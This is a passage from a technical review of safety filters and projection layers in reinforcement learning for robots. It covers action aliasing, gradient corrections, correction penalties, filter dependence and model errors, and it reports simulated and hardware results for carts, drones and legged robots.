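With several inputs, projection usually hides only part of a proposal. For example, suppose a robot moves on a floor with accelerations $a_x$ and $a_y$, and a wall limits $a_x$ to 1/3. The proposals (0.5, 0.2) and (1, 0.2) both become (1/3, 0.2). The learner can't compare proposals that differ only in how far they exceed this limit, but it can still compare movements along the wall. If a second wall limits $a_y$ to 1/2, every proposal that exceeds both limits becomes (1/3, 1/2), and the learner can't compare these proposals in either direction.

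The general statement uses the normal cone. For a convex set of safe actions $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ and a point $b$ on its boundary, the normal cone is

$$N(b) = \{\, n : n^\top (a - b) \le 0 \ \text{ for all } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \,\}.$$

The normal cone at $b$ contains the directions that point straight out of the set at $b$. There is one such direction if $b$ lies on a flat side, and a wedge of them if $b$ is a corner. Projection sends every proposal $b + n$, with $n$ in the normal cone, to $b$.

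Markgraf and colleagues assume that the set of safe actions is convex so that the closest safe action is unique. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, a tiny change in the proposal near the dividing line can switch the side on which the executed action takes it. The policy then has to learn with an executed action that jumps at that line, as well as regions where different proposals lead to the same action.

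### The layer in the environment or inside the policy

How aliasing affects the learner depends on whether the designer treats the layer as part of the environment or as the last stage of the policy. If the layer is part of the environment, as in the convergence theorem, the critic estimates the return of *proposed* actions. If it is the last stage of the policy, the critic estimates the return of *executed* actions, and the algorithm differentiates through the projection to compute how a change in the weights would alter the executed action.

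For a deterministic policy $a = \pi_\theta(s)$ with the layer in the environment, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\ \nabla_a Q^{\text{env}}(s,a)\big].$$

With the layer $\phi$ inside the policy, and $\bar a = \phi(s,a)$ as the executed action, it is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\ \nabla_a \phi(s,a)\ \nabla_{\bar a} Q(s,\bar a)\big].$$

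The extra factor $\nabla_a\phi$ is the Jacobian of the projection, a matrix that describes how the executed action responds to the proposal. For the cart it is 1 below the limit of 1/3 and 0 above it. For the robot beside one wall it is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which deletes the $a_x$ part of any gradient and keeps the $a_y$ part. The matrix has lost rank, meaning that it passes on fewer independent directions than there are inputs. The effect is the same in recent designs that differentiate through a filter, such as *SAFTER* (2026), where the projection removes the part of the policy's gradient perpendicular to the active constraint.

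When the layer is part of the environment, the policy gradient does not include the layer's Jacobian. An exact critic would still assign the same value to all proposals that lead to the same executed action, because a proposal's value is the value of the action the robot executes, $Q^{\text{env}}(s,a) = Q(s,\phi(s,a))$. By the chain rule, exact critics would therefore give both designs the same gradient, including where it is zero.

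The designs behave differently in practice because real critics are neural networks. With the layer outside the policy, the critic learns the flat region from data and usually gets it slightly wrong, and the remaining slope may be enough to move the policy out of that region. If the layer is inside the policy, the algorithm computes the projection's derivative exactly, so its zeros are always present. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect aliasing to do more damage in this second design.

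An inexact critic doesn't reliably help, though. In one fixed state of a simulated quadrotor, Markgraf and colleagues trained a critic through the layer and used it to update a policy 50 times. The proposals never reached the safe set, and projecting the last one would not have given the best safe action. The leftover slope can also lead the policy towards unsafe proposals. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) warn that critics can overvalue such proposals when the filter has corrected their consequences. They trained simulated robots with SAC and a one-step filter, and when the filter was removed, the robots collided in 98 per cent of episodes.

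### Unbiased gradients

Gros and colleagues studied a related problem in 2020. An algorithm that ignores the projection may follow a gradient that is wrong as well as missing a direction.

For Q-learning, their remedy of choosing the safe action with the highest estimated value has to apply during learning too. The training target for each step includes the value of the best next action, and that maximum must range over safe actions only:

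$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s')} Q(s',a').$$

The robot never executes unsafe actions, so the critic has no data on them and may rate them far too highly. Maximising the learned $Q$ over only the safe set keeps these ratings out of the critic's targets. SARSA doesn't need this restriction because it uses the next action the robot actually takes. The restricted maximum can be harder to compute than the closest safe action. Finding the closest safe action is often a convex problem, but *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) points out that maximising a learned $Q$ over the safe set is generally nonconvex.

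In policy gradient methods, the error arises when the critic evaluates executed actions but the algorithm leaves out the Jacobian. Suppose the robot beside the wall would gain 3 units of return per unit of $a_x$ and 1 per unit of $a_y$. The correct gradient is (0, 1), since the robot can't accelerate any harder towards the wall. Without the Jacobian, the algorithm uses (3, 1) and keeps raising the proposed $a_x$, which has no effect on the executed action. Because the policy uses the same weights in other states, these updates may worsen its behaviour there.

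Gros and colleagues derive the missing factor for a general safe set:

$$M = \mathcal{N}\,(\mathcal{N}^\top H\, \mathcal{N})^{-1} \mathcal{N}^\top.$$

The columns of $\mathcal{N}$ are the directions along the active constraints, and $H$ describes how the boundary curves. If the boundary is flat, $H$ is the identity and $M$ only removes the part perpendicular to the boundary. A curved boundary also makes $M$ shrink the part along it, by half for a disc-shaped safe set of radius 1 and a proposal at distance 2 from the centre.

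This correction removes the bias but does nothing about aliasing. When the cart's policy proposes 0.8, the correct gradient is zero.

### Policies that propose at random

Many algorithms use a stochastic policy, which draws each proposal from a probability distribution. Projection moves some of that probability onto the boundary. If the cart's policy draws evenly from −1 to 1, a third of its executed actions are exactly 1/3, and an ordinary probability density cannot give a single value a positive probability. The usual gradient formula uses the logarithm of this density, so it doesn't work for executed actions.

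Gros and colleagues prove that the algorithm can use the density of the proposal together with the advantage of the executed action:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\ A(s,\phi(s,a))\big].$$

The advantage $A$ is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Algorithms such as A2C, a standard actor-critic method, estimate it from rewards and a critic that rates only states, using $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which has no action term. The estimate is therefore the same whether the designer treats the safety layer as part of the environment or part of the policy. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs make identical updates at every step if they start from the same weights.

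Aliased proposals still earn the same advantage on average, but random draws can fall outside the aliased set. Suppose the cart's policy proposes 0.8 on average, with normally distributed noise. If the standard deviation is 0.3, about 6 per cent of the draws fall below 1/3 and let the learner observe a different executed action. If it is 0.1, only about two in a million do. A policy whose standard deviation shrinks too early can therefore get stuck much like a deterministic one.

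### When the projection is a trajectory optimiser

Most of this theory concerns a single action and an explicit set of safe actions. Gros and colleagues extend it to projection by model predictive control. For the basic predictive safety filter, both gradient results still hold if the solution varies smoothly with the proposal. Gros and colleagues illustrate the stochastic case on one small simulated system with a ten-step optimiser.

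If the optimiser's cost also depends on what the policy will propose later, as in the multi-step filter of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, changing the policy's weights also changes the filter. The correction for deterministic policies then needs extra terms, and the formula for stochastic policies no longer holds in its current form.

Such a cost can reduce aliasing, however. In the earlier example of the cart with a multi-step filter, which expects a proposal of +1 at the next step, a first proposal $a$ leads to the executed action

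$$u_0 = \frac{4a - 9}{13}.$$

This filter changes a proposal of 1 to −0.38 and a proposal of 1/3 to −0.59, whereas the basic filter returns 1/3 for both. The signal is weak because changing the proposal by 0.1 changes the executed action by only about 0.03. This filter also alters proposals that the basic filter would leave unchanged. No experiment discussed here tests whether it helps learning.

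Different subgoals can also produce the same path if they lie at different depths inside a hazard and the optimiser strictly keeps the path out of it. With the fixed multiplier that Yang and colleagues used during training, the path still changes slightly with the subgoal, so the policy has a small gradient to follow. In the simplified case with one waypoint and $\lambda = 9$, moving the subgoal by 10 cm inside the margin moves the end of the path by 1 cm.

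### Three ways to restore a direction

The most common remedy is a correction penalty, a reward deduction that grows with the distance between proposed and executed action:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a)) - w\,\|a - \phi(s,a)\|^2.$$

For the cart, the penalty is $w(a - \tfrac13)^2$ for any proposal above 1/3, and its contribution to the slope of the reward is

$$-2w\left(a - \tfrac13\right).$$

With $w = 0.3$, the slope is −0.4 at a proposal of 1 and −0.1 at 0.5, so training now pushes the proposal down. The slope reaches zero at 1/3, where the ordinary reward starts to vary with the proposal again and can guide learning.

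In principle, the penalty does not lower the best return if the layer leaves safe proposals unchanged, because a policy can avoid the penalty by proposing the action the layer would execute. In practice, a policy explores with random noise. If its best action lies on the limit, the noise pushes some proposals past the limit and they are penalised, so the policy may learn to stay further away than it needs to.

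The penalty works when the layer is part of the environment, because the critic includes the penalty in the value of each proposal. It does not help when the layer is inside the policy, because the critic then rates executed actions and the Jacobian removes the perpendicular component of the gradient, whatever the reward contains. Designers instead subtract $w\,\|a - \phi(s,a)\|^2$ from the policy's own training objective for each sample, without involving a critic. For the cart, this term produces the same slope of $-2w(a - \tfrac13)$.

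The per-sample loss considers only the present correction, so it can push a proposal to the edge of the safe set but no further. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a penalty critic, a second critic $Q^{\text{pen}}(s,a)$ that estimates the discounted sum of present and future penalties. The gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a\phi(s,a)\,\nabla_{\bar a} Q(s,\bar a)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a Q^{\text{pen}}(s,a)\big].$$

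The second term bypasses the projection, so the Jacobian cannot cancel it.

Future penalties can differ even between safe proposals. Suppose the cart's policy will propose +1 again a second from now. If the cart accelerates at 1/3 now, the filter must then impose −1, a correction of 2 and a penalty of $4w$. If the cart doesn't accelerate now, the filter can then allow −0.5, a correction of 1.5 and a penalty of $2.25w$. The per-sample loss is zero for both 1/3 and 0, but the penalty critic predicts a lower penalty for 0 and can move the policy away from the limit.

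### Results on four simulated tasks

Markgraf and colleagues compared the designs on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, steering a point robot past obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each version seven times, using A2C for stochastic policies and TD3, a successor to DDPG, for deterministic ones. Their safety layer used a one-step projection rather than a trajectory optimiser.

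The table gives mean returns for TD3, where values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the return with the best of four penalty weights, which gives the remedies some advantage over the plain versions.

| Task | In environment: plain | With correction penalty | Inside policy: plain | With per-sample loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
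| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, the layer inside the policy did clearly worse on every task except the pendulum. Several of its runs never converged, and its results varied widely between runs. The layer in the environment had no such failures, which fits the idea that an imperfect critic makes the flat regions less flat. As predicted, the two designs gave identical results with A2C.

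Both remedies for the layer inside the policy raised its returns on all four tasks. Which one worked better depended on where the best action lay. In the balancing tasks, and often in energy management, good performance and safety go together, so the best action tends to be well inside the safe set, where the penalty critic can reach it. In the navigation task, an obstacle always lies between start and goal, and the shortest route runs along the safety limit. The per-sample loss worked better there because it steers the policy directly to that limit.

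After these remedies, the better version with the layer inside the policy matched or beat, on each task, the version that treated the layer as part of the environment and penalised corrections. It needed 3 to 12 times as much computation, mainly to differentiate through the projection, whereas the correction penalty added almost no computation.

The popular correction penalty gave inconsistent results. It clearly helped TD3 on the quadrotor, where interventions per episode fell from 194 to 46 at the largest weight. On the pendulum, however, every weight lowered TD3's return, down to −45.5 at $w = 2$. A2C was even more sensitive to the penalty weight, with a pendulum return of −177 without a remedy, −25 at a weight of 0.5 and −156 at a weight of 2. The per-sample loss raised A2C's pendulum return to about −8 or better at every weight. In the navigation task, every remedy made A2C worse.

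### Gradients from a differentiable simulator

Some algorithms rely less on a critic and more on a simulator that can calculate how the reward changes with the action. They usually learn from fewer interactions, but they also lose the smoothing that an approximate critic provides. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained one such algorithm, SHAC, through one-step safety layers. They prove that the projection's Jacobian has full rank for safe proposals and reduced rank for unsafe ones. If the action has a single component, as with the cart or their pendulum, reduced rank means that the gradient is zero.

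Two of ten pendulum runs got stuck with projection, one with projection plus a per-sample loss, and one with no safety layer, so these counts are weak evidence. The quadrotor results are clearer, with SHAC averaging −157 without a safety layer and −333 with plain projection. Adding the per-sample loss closed most of that gap.

Walter and colleagues also tested a layer that avoids aliasing by design. The ray mask pulls every proposal towards the centre of the safe set and squeezes the full range of actions into the safe range. The cart's safe range runs from −1 to 1/3, with its centre at −1/3. Proposals above the centre move halfway towards it:

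$$\phi(a) = -\tfrac13 + \tfrac12\left(a + \tfrac13\right).$$

A proposal of 1 becomes 1/3, a proposal of 0.5 becomes 0.08, and a proposal of 1/3 becomes 0. Different proposals now always lead to different actions, and the policy can still reach every safe action, but the layer also alters proposals that were already safe.

With the ray mask, none of SHAC's 30 runs across three tasks got stuck, and its quadrotor return rose to −251. But the mask took nearly twice as long to compute as projection, and PPO did much worse with it in an energy task, averaging −339,006, compared with −2,293 with projection, not counting three failed projection runs. Walter and colleagues attribute this to the mask weakening the signal along the direction in which it squeezes the actions.

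### Runs that never learned

Markgraf and colleagues found no convergence failures with the layer in the environment, but Kushwaha and Biron (2026) did in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained SAC to control a simulated cart with a pole on top, using a one-step filter with a learned model, and ran two versions of the task with five seeds each. Four of the ten runs never learned, with returns between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 for the others.

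In one stalled run, the filter had collapsed 55 per cent of the action range onto a single action. The critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, including the part where proposals still had different effects, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run. SAC draws random proposals but improves the policy by following the critic's slope at those proposals, so a flat critic gives it no direction for improvement. Kushwaha and Biron conclude that if much of the range collapses early in training, the critic learns estimates that don't depend on the action.

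Kushwaha and Biron then added a correction penalty, scaled to the width of the action range. With a weight of 0.3, all four stalled runs recovered fully, with returns of 134 to 137 and no violations, and the healthy runs were unaffected. With a weight of 1, one run recovered only partly. The recovery is the most direct evidence that aliasing caused the stalls, because the penalty was aimed at the flat region. But it comes from a single simulated system, which they also used to choose the weight.

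Training the critic on executed actions instead did not solve the problem, because the policy update then searches for the best proposal in regions where the critic has no data. Even with the penalty, one of ten runs stalled, and the extra filter calculations made training about six times slower. The average return on that version of the task was 115, but one run ended at 31.

Gadipudi and colleagues avoid this mismatch by using the critic to evaluate only executed actions. They train the policy to imitate these actions, giving more weight to those that turned out well. Because the filter keeps the robots away from near-collisions, they also train the policy on artificial near-collision states, labelled with the filter's outputs.

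The stalled runs do not contradict the convergence theorem, which assumes an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems. Table-based Q-learning is guaranteed to do so, but SAC with neural networks is not. Q-learning also handles aliasing easily. Suppose it tries the proposals 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 on the cart and learns that the first is worth 6 and the others 4. It compares all four values and picks 0, so the three equal values do no harm. A method that follows slopes compares only neighbouring proposals, so if it starts at 2/3, it finds nothing better.

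## Training with the layer switched on: speed, reliability and dependence

An engineer can avoid these stalls by training the policy without a safety layer and adding the layer only when the robot is deployed. Training is then ordinary reinforcement learning, with no aliasing and no solver to wait for. The robot will break constraints while it learns, but this does no harm in a simulator. But because the policy was trained without the layer, it may work badly with it.

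### Adding the layer only at deployment

Sometimes the layer can only be added after training, because nobody knows about the hazard during training. Spalter, Roberts and Hiatt (2024), in *Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, used SAC to train a simulated seven-joint arm to carry an object across a table, and then placed a block on the table. A trajectory optimiser between the policy and the arm plans a short collision-free path towards each joint position the policy proposes.

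Without the optimiser, the arm collided in every episode when the block stood in its way, in 86 per cent when the block was partly in the way, and in 32 per cent when it was further off. With the optimiser, the arm never collided. It completed the task every time in the two easier layouts, but only 83 per cent of the time when the block stood in its way, because it sometimes failed to find a path around. The policy had learned to cross a clear table, and the optimiser plans only to the next proposed position, so it cannot reliably find a long detour.

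When the designer knows the constraints in advance, training with the layer usually works better. In the robot game of Wu and colleagues, policies trained with a filter won more often than those given the same filter afterwards. *FAITH*, which uses a learned filter and no trajectory optimiser, makes a similar comparison with a simulated car circling quickly between walls. Policies trained through the filter averaged a return of 19.2 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Those trained without its corrections averaged 9.0 and varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.2. But three seeds are few, and choosing the safest of three late checkpoints from each run may have hidden some instability.

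### Three changes to training

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested a predictive safety filter on a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor. The policy sets the thrust of the four rotors 50 times a second to follow a three-dimensional figure-eight in five seconds. Each step earns at most 1, so the highest possible return is 250. The position limits are 5 per cent tighter than the path, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break them. There are also limits on speed, tilt and rotation. The filter plans 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, ahead. The team trained each version with PPO and five seeds.

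They made three changes to ordinary training, separately and in every combination:

- **Filtering actions.** The drone executes the filter's output, while PPO records the proposed action.
- **Penalising corrections.** The reward falls with the square of the correction, which also gives the policy a direction for improvement where proposals are aliased.
- **Safe resets.** Every episode starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan.

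Training needs the safe reset because a state can satisfy every limit and still make a violation unavoidable, as when a cart is too close to the wall to brake in time. The training program therefore draws a random starting state, runs the filter on it, and draws again if the filter finds no plan.

Safe resets clearly sped up learning and raised the final return. Filtering almost eliminated violations, especially when combined with safe resets. The correction penalty reduced violations, smoothed the flight and raised the return. The version with all three changes learned best, reached the highest return and had the fewest violations.

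Safe resets complicate the comparison with standard training, because standard training also has to learn from hopeless starting states. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) reran earlier comparisons using the original code and found that some had given easier starting states only to the safe method. Once they corrected this and other inconsistencies, almost all the claimed improvement disappeared. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues avoid part of the problem by testing safe resets separately and evaluating every finished policy from the same 100 safe starting states. Even so, some of the combined method's advantage in learning speed comes from its easier starts.

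### Fewer interactions, but slower steps

The versions with both filtering and safe resets, including the one with all three changes, reached 80 per cent of their final return ten times sooner than standard training and needed 2.5 times fewer interactions to pass a return of 200.

The two figures differ because they describe different stages of learning. Final returns were about 214 with all three changes and 200 with standard training. Eighty per cent of those is about 171 and 160, which a drone can earn by roughly following the path. A return of 200 is close to the best that standard training achieved. The filter helps most at the beginning, when an unprotected drone spends much of its time in states that are useless for the task. The gap narrows later, when both policies are refining their tracking. For example, if the protected policy took 100,000 interactions to reach 80 per cent and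 800,000 to reach 200, while the standard policy took 1 million and 2 million, the ratios would be 10 and 2.5.

Training with the filter took fewer interactions but not always less time, because solving the filter's optimisation problem raised the time per training step about fivefold, from 2.3 to 11.6 milliseconds. In that simulator, training with the filter took about half as long as standard training to reach 80 per cent of the final return, but about twice as long to reach a return of 200.

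Tuning the standard method narrowed the gap further. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried several penalties for constraint violations in standard training and several weights for the correction penalty. The fastest protected policy reached 80 per cent seven times sooner than the fastest standard one, and reached a return of 200 with 1.8 times fewer interactions.

The percentage by which the filter slows training depends on the simulator and the filter. Training for the hardware tests used a more detailed simulator that included the drone's onboard software, and a filter with a linear model and only ten planned steps. Each training step took 16.4 milliseconds with the filter and 14.4 without it. If a policy trains on a real robot, a filter that always finishes before the next control step adds no time, so the reduction in interactions also shortens training.

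The benefit also depends on the task. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that filtering sped up learning more when safety was harder to ensure. In line with this, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* reports a larger gain on the Circle task than on the Goal task.

### Safety and final performance

The table shows results for the simulated drone. In standard training, the penalty is a fixed deduction for each violating step. With all three changes, it is the weight on the squared correction. "Input changes" measures how abruptly the rotor commands varied during a filtered flight.

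| Training | Penalty | Return with filter | Return without filter | Input changes | Violating training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| Standard | 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 | 78.0% |
| Standard | 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Standard | 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| All three changes | 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| All three changes | 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
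| All three changes | 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| All three changes | 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

The clearest benefit is safety during training. Violations fell from 82.8 per cent of steps in standard training to 0.22 per cent with the filter on. A few remained because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the state limits so that the solver could always return a plan. The finished policies had no violations with the filter on. The figure for standard training is high partly because the path in the task itself leaves the permitted area.

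The best protected policy earned a final return of 214.1, only about 2 per cent more than the best standard policy's 210.3. The standard deviation was about 14 in both cases.

That standard deviation combines five training seeds with 100 starting states, so it does not show how much training runs differed. The study is therefore good evidence of faster and safer learning, but not of more consistent learning. It also suggests that the method is less sensitive to its settings, because standard training failed to converge with a violation penalty above 1, while the protected version learned at all four correction weights from 0.1 to 100. However, the two penalties are on different scales, so these ranges are not directly comparable.

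Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew simulation-trained policies on a real Crazyflie, five times each, always with the filter on. The task was a flat figure-eight, flown twice in 15 seconds, with a maximum return of 375. The best protected policy scored 316.1. Policies from standard training scored 263.5 without a penalty and 311.7 with a violation penalty of 1. Most of the apparent 20 per cent gain from protected training therefore disappears when standard training includes a suitable penalty. The reported spreads come from repeated flights and again do not measure variation between seeds.

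During the simulated training for these flights, protected policies violated constraints on 2.7 to 11.9 per cent of steps, depending on the correction weight. Standard training violated them on 14.3 per cent of steps with the penalty and 47.7 per cent without it. The simulator included random disturbances and noise, so the filter's model was less accurate than in the first experiment.

### Chattering

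The figure-eight path makes chattering likely, where the policy and filter rapidly work against each other at a limit. The path's outer edges lie outside the permitted area, so a policy that simply follows it keeps steering the drone towards the limit and the filter keeps pushing the drone back.

One remedy is to change the filter, as in the multi-step version. The filter's objective could also penalise abrupt input changes, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue against this in their earlier work because the penalty also alters safe proposals.

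Training with the filter changes the policy instead. If pushing against the limit leads to poor tracking, the policy receives less reward and can learn to turn earlier. The correction penalty strengthens this effect because it lowers the reward for each unsafe proposal, even when the drone tracks well. In simulation, the measure of input changes was 16.4 for standard training without a penalty, 7.5 with all three changes and a correction weight of 1, and 3.8 with a weight of 10.

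A violation penalty also smoothed the standard policies. At a weight of 0.1, their chattering figure was 4.7, lower than that of the protected policy with the highest return. On the real drone, standard training with a violation penalty of 1 produced the smoothest flights. So much of the reduction in chattering seems to come from penalising behaviour near the limits, which an engineer can do without filtering during training.

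### Dependence on the filter

A policy depends on its filter if it performs well only while the filter is active. The cart policy that always proposes +1 is an extreme case. It gets credit for a safe stop that it never learned to make, and without the filter the cart would hit the wall.

Some drone policies depended heavily on the filter. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed it, the return fell from 212.6 to 11.2 with a correction weight of 0.1. It fell to 31.2 with a weight of 1, which had given the highest filtered return. With a weight of 10, the average return was still 210.7, but the standard deviation rose from 14 to 50.

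A high return without the filter does not mean that the policy is safe. All the drone policies broke constraints once the filter was off, including those with large penalties. The standard policies got higher returns without it, partly because they could follow the path beyond the limits.

Hamilton and colleagues studied dependence on a larger scale by training 880 policies, with ten seeds per configuration. They used PPO and SAC with four types of filter, none of which searches for a full trajectory, and tested each policy with the filter on and off. They concluded that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence. PPO benefited more from the filter than SAC did.

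The correction penalty and the filter have different effects, and Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested them separately in *CBF-RL*. They trained a simulated point robot to reach a goal among obstacles, using a one-step filter, a safety reward, both or neither. The safety reward penalises unsafe proposals and large corrections. The table gives success rates in 1,000 random layouts.

| Used during training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
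|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

With the filter removed, the policy trained with it but without a safety reward did worse than one trained with neither. Almost all the improvement in unfiltered performance came from the reward, because adding the filter to the reward during training raised success only from 91.9 to 92.7 per cent. The filter made more difference when random disturbances affected the robot's motion. The combined method then succeeded 91.7 per cent of the time, compared with 87.6 per cent for the reward alone. These results come from a single navigation task and do not show how much training runs varied.

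The aim of that work is to run robots without a filter, because humanoids have noisy sensors and little time for computation. A real humanoid trained with both components avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. However, the point robot failed in about 7 per cent of layouts without its filter, so an application that needs a safety guarantee would have to keep the filter.

### A drifting car

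In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues used a filter that plans ten steps ahead to help train a simulated car to drift, or slide through a bend under control. The policy, trained with DDPG, chooses the curvature of the path and estimates the road's friction. The filter adjusts the curvature to keep the car within 1.5 m of the reference path and pointing roughly along it. A model predictive controller then calculates the steering and drive force.

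With the filter, the policy improved faster and reached higher average rewards. In an early episode, the filter made large corrections, but the car still strayed so far from the path that the episode ended. The filter has no terminal safe set, so it does not ensure that the car can recover after the planned steps. Later in training, the policy proposed smoother curves and the filter had less to correct.

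Corrections shrank even though the reward did not penalise them. One likely reason is that the reward already penalised deviations of more than 1.5 m, the same limit the filter enforced, so the policy could get more reward by learning to stay within that limit on its own.

The finished policies' average heading error was 42 per cent lower with the filter than without it, and their average sideways deviation was 26 per cent lower. It is unclear how much of this came from better training, because the filter was also active during the test. The filter also penalises changes in curvature, which could steady the car whatever the policy had learned.

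Training took 19 hours 15 minutes with the filter and 16 hours 43 minutes without it, about 15 per cent longer, although the filtered policy needed fewer episodes to reach comparable performance. Zhou and colleagues suggest removing the filter after enough training when computing time is short. They did not test this, and the drone results show why it needs testing. The evidence on learning is one reward curve per method, smoothed over 50 episodes, so it does not show whether other seeds would behave the same way.

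### Looking ahead and learning through the filter

*SAFTER* (2026) tests whether a filter that uses predicted future states helps more than one that uses only the current state. A SAC policy guides a simulated four-legged robot past obstacles by choosing its forward, sideways and turning speeds. The filter predicts a stopping manoeuvre over the next four seconds and checks it at 20 moments against obstacle points from a laser scanner. It combines these checks into a single smooth condition and uses a formula to calculate the smallest correction that satisfies it. The manoeuvre is always the same kind of stop, so the filter does not search among alternatives as a trajectory optimiser would.

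Over five seeds, SAFTER needed an average of 4.06 million interactions to first reach 90 per cent success in training, 31 per cent fewer than SAC without a filter. It needed 34 to 35 per cent fewer than two versions whose filters checked only the current state, which learned slightly more slowly than SAC with no filter. A version that enforced SAFTER's combined condition with a numerical solver instead of a formula needed 4.13 million, so the gain came mainly from looking ahead rather than from the formula.

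The formula's main advantage is speed. SAFTER corrected a batch of 100 actions in 2.5 milliseconds, while a solver that enforced every safety check separately took 2.5 seconds. Speed matters for training because the study ran 256 simulated robots in parallel.

The number of interactions needed to reach 90 per cent success also varied less between seeds for SAFTER (standard deviation 0.08 million) than for the version with the solver (0.43 million). With five runs, one slow run could account for the larger figure. Both versions look ahead, so this difference does not show that filtering itself makes training more consistent. The measure also records only when a run first reached 90 per cent, even if its performance later fell.

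SAFTER's policies did not depend heavily on the filter. On the training maps, they succeeded in 99.7 per cent of episodes with it and 95.1 per cent without it. For one of the filters that checked only the current state, the figures were 90.1 and 76.6 per cent.

The next test used three new maps with obstacles progressively less like those in training. The table gives success rates, with the filter active for every method that has one. The last three rows show variants of SAFTER that are trained differently but use the same filter.

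| Method | Small change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC without filter | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% |
| Filter for current state only, with solver | 58.8% | 43.2% | 18.0% |
| Look-ahead filter, with solver | 99.4% | 75.0% | 67.4% |
| SAFTER | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| SAFTER, filter's derivative ignored | 89.8% | 41.6% | 6.2% |
| SAFTER, no correction penalty | 95.6% | 94.4% | 76.2% |
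| SAFTER, neither derivative nor penalty | 76.8% | 9.0% | 2.0% |

Both look-ahead filters did much better than the other methods in the table on the three new maps, but neither beat the other on all three. The published spreads describe variation between batches of test episodes, so they give little indication of whether retraining with other seeds would change the order. On two real courses, SAFTER succeeded in 73 and 77 per cent of 30 trials each, compared with 63 and 17 per cent for the best competing methods. It did this partly by keeping further from obstacles, which made it slower. Its successful runs on the easiest new map took 30.7 seconds on average, compared with 26.8 for SAC without a filter.

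Ignoring the filter's derivative reduced success on the most altered map from 61.4 to 6.2 per cent. In this version, the critic still evaluates executed actions, but the policy update assumes that every change in the proposed action reaches the robot in full. Gros and colleagues identified this missing-Jacobian error in 2020. SAFTER's action has three components and its filter imposes one combined condition, so when the filter is active, the correct derivative usually still leaves the policy two directions to learn from. This may be why training through the filter worked well here but often stalled in Markgraf and colleagues' experiments.

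Removing the correction penalty slightly lowered the success rate on the map most like those in training, but raised it on the other two, from 88.6 to 94.4 per cent and from 61.4 to 76.2 per cent. A penalty that trains a policy to work without its filter can therefore make the combined system less effective in unfamiliar surroundings, where the policy may need more corrections.

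## When the model or the optimiser is wrong

A predictive safety filter guarantees safety only while its assumptions about the machine, the surroundings and the solver hold. In the example of the cart approaching the wall, the filter plans four inputs with no margins. It lets the cart accelerate at 1/3 m/s² and relies on hard braking afterwards to stop it exactly at the wall, so an error in any one of these assumptions can cause a collision.

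| What must hold | Fault | Effect on the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate dynamics | The brakes respond one second late | Braking starts 33 cm from the wall, at 2.67 m/s |
| Correct obstacle positions | The wall is 20 cm nearer than the sensor reports | The cart reaches the wall before it can stop |
| Accurate tracking | The cart runs 10 cm ahead of its plan | The stopping point moves to 10.1 m |
| A feasible solution | A push from behind raises the speed | No plan stops in time, so the solver finds none |
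| Enough actuator force | The brakes are 10 per cent weaker than in the model | The cart needs 3.02 m to stop and has 2.83 m |

Tubes account for model errors within a known bound. If the solver runs late, the filter uses the stored plan from the previous step. Most practical filters also use slack variables and safety margins.

### Slack variables

A slack variable $\xi_i$ lets the plan exceed a limit at step $i$ at a price:

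$$\min_{u,\,\xi}\ \|u_0 - u^{\text{prop}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x_i,u_i) \le \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

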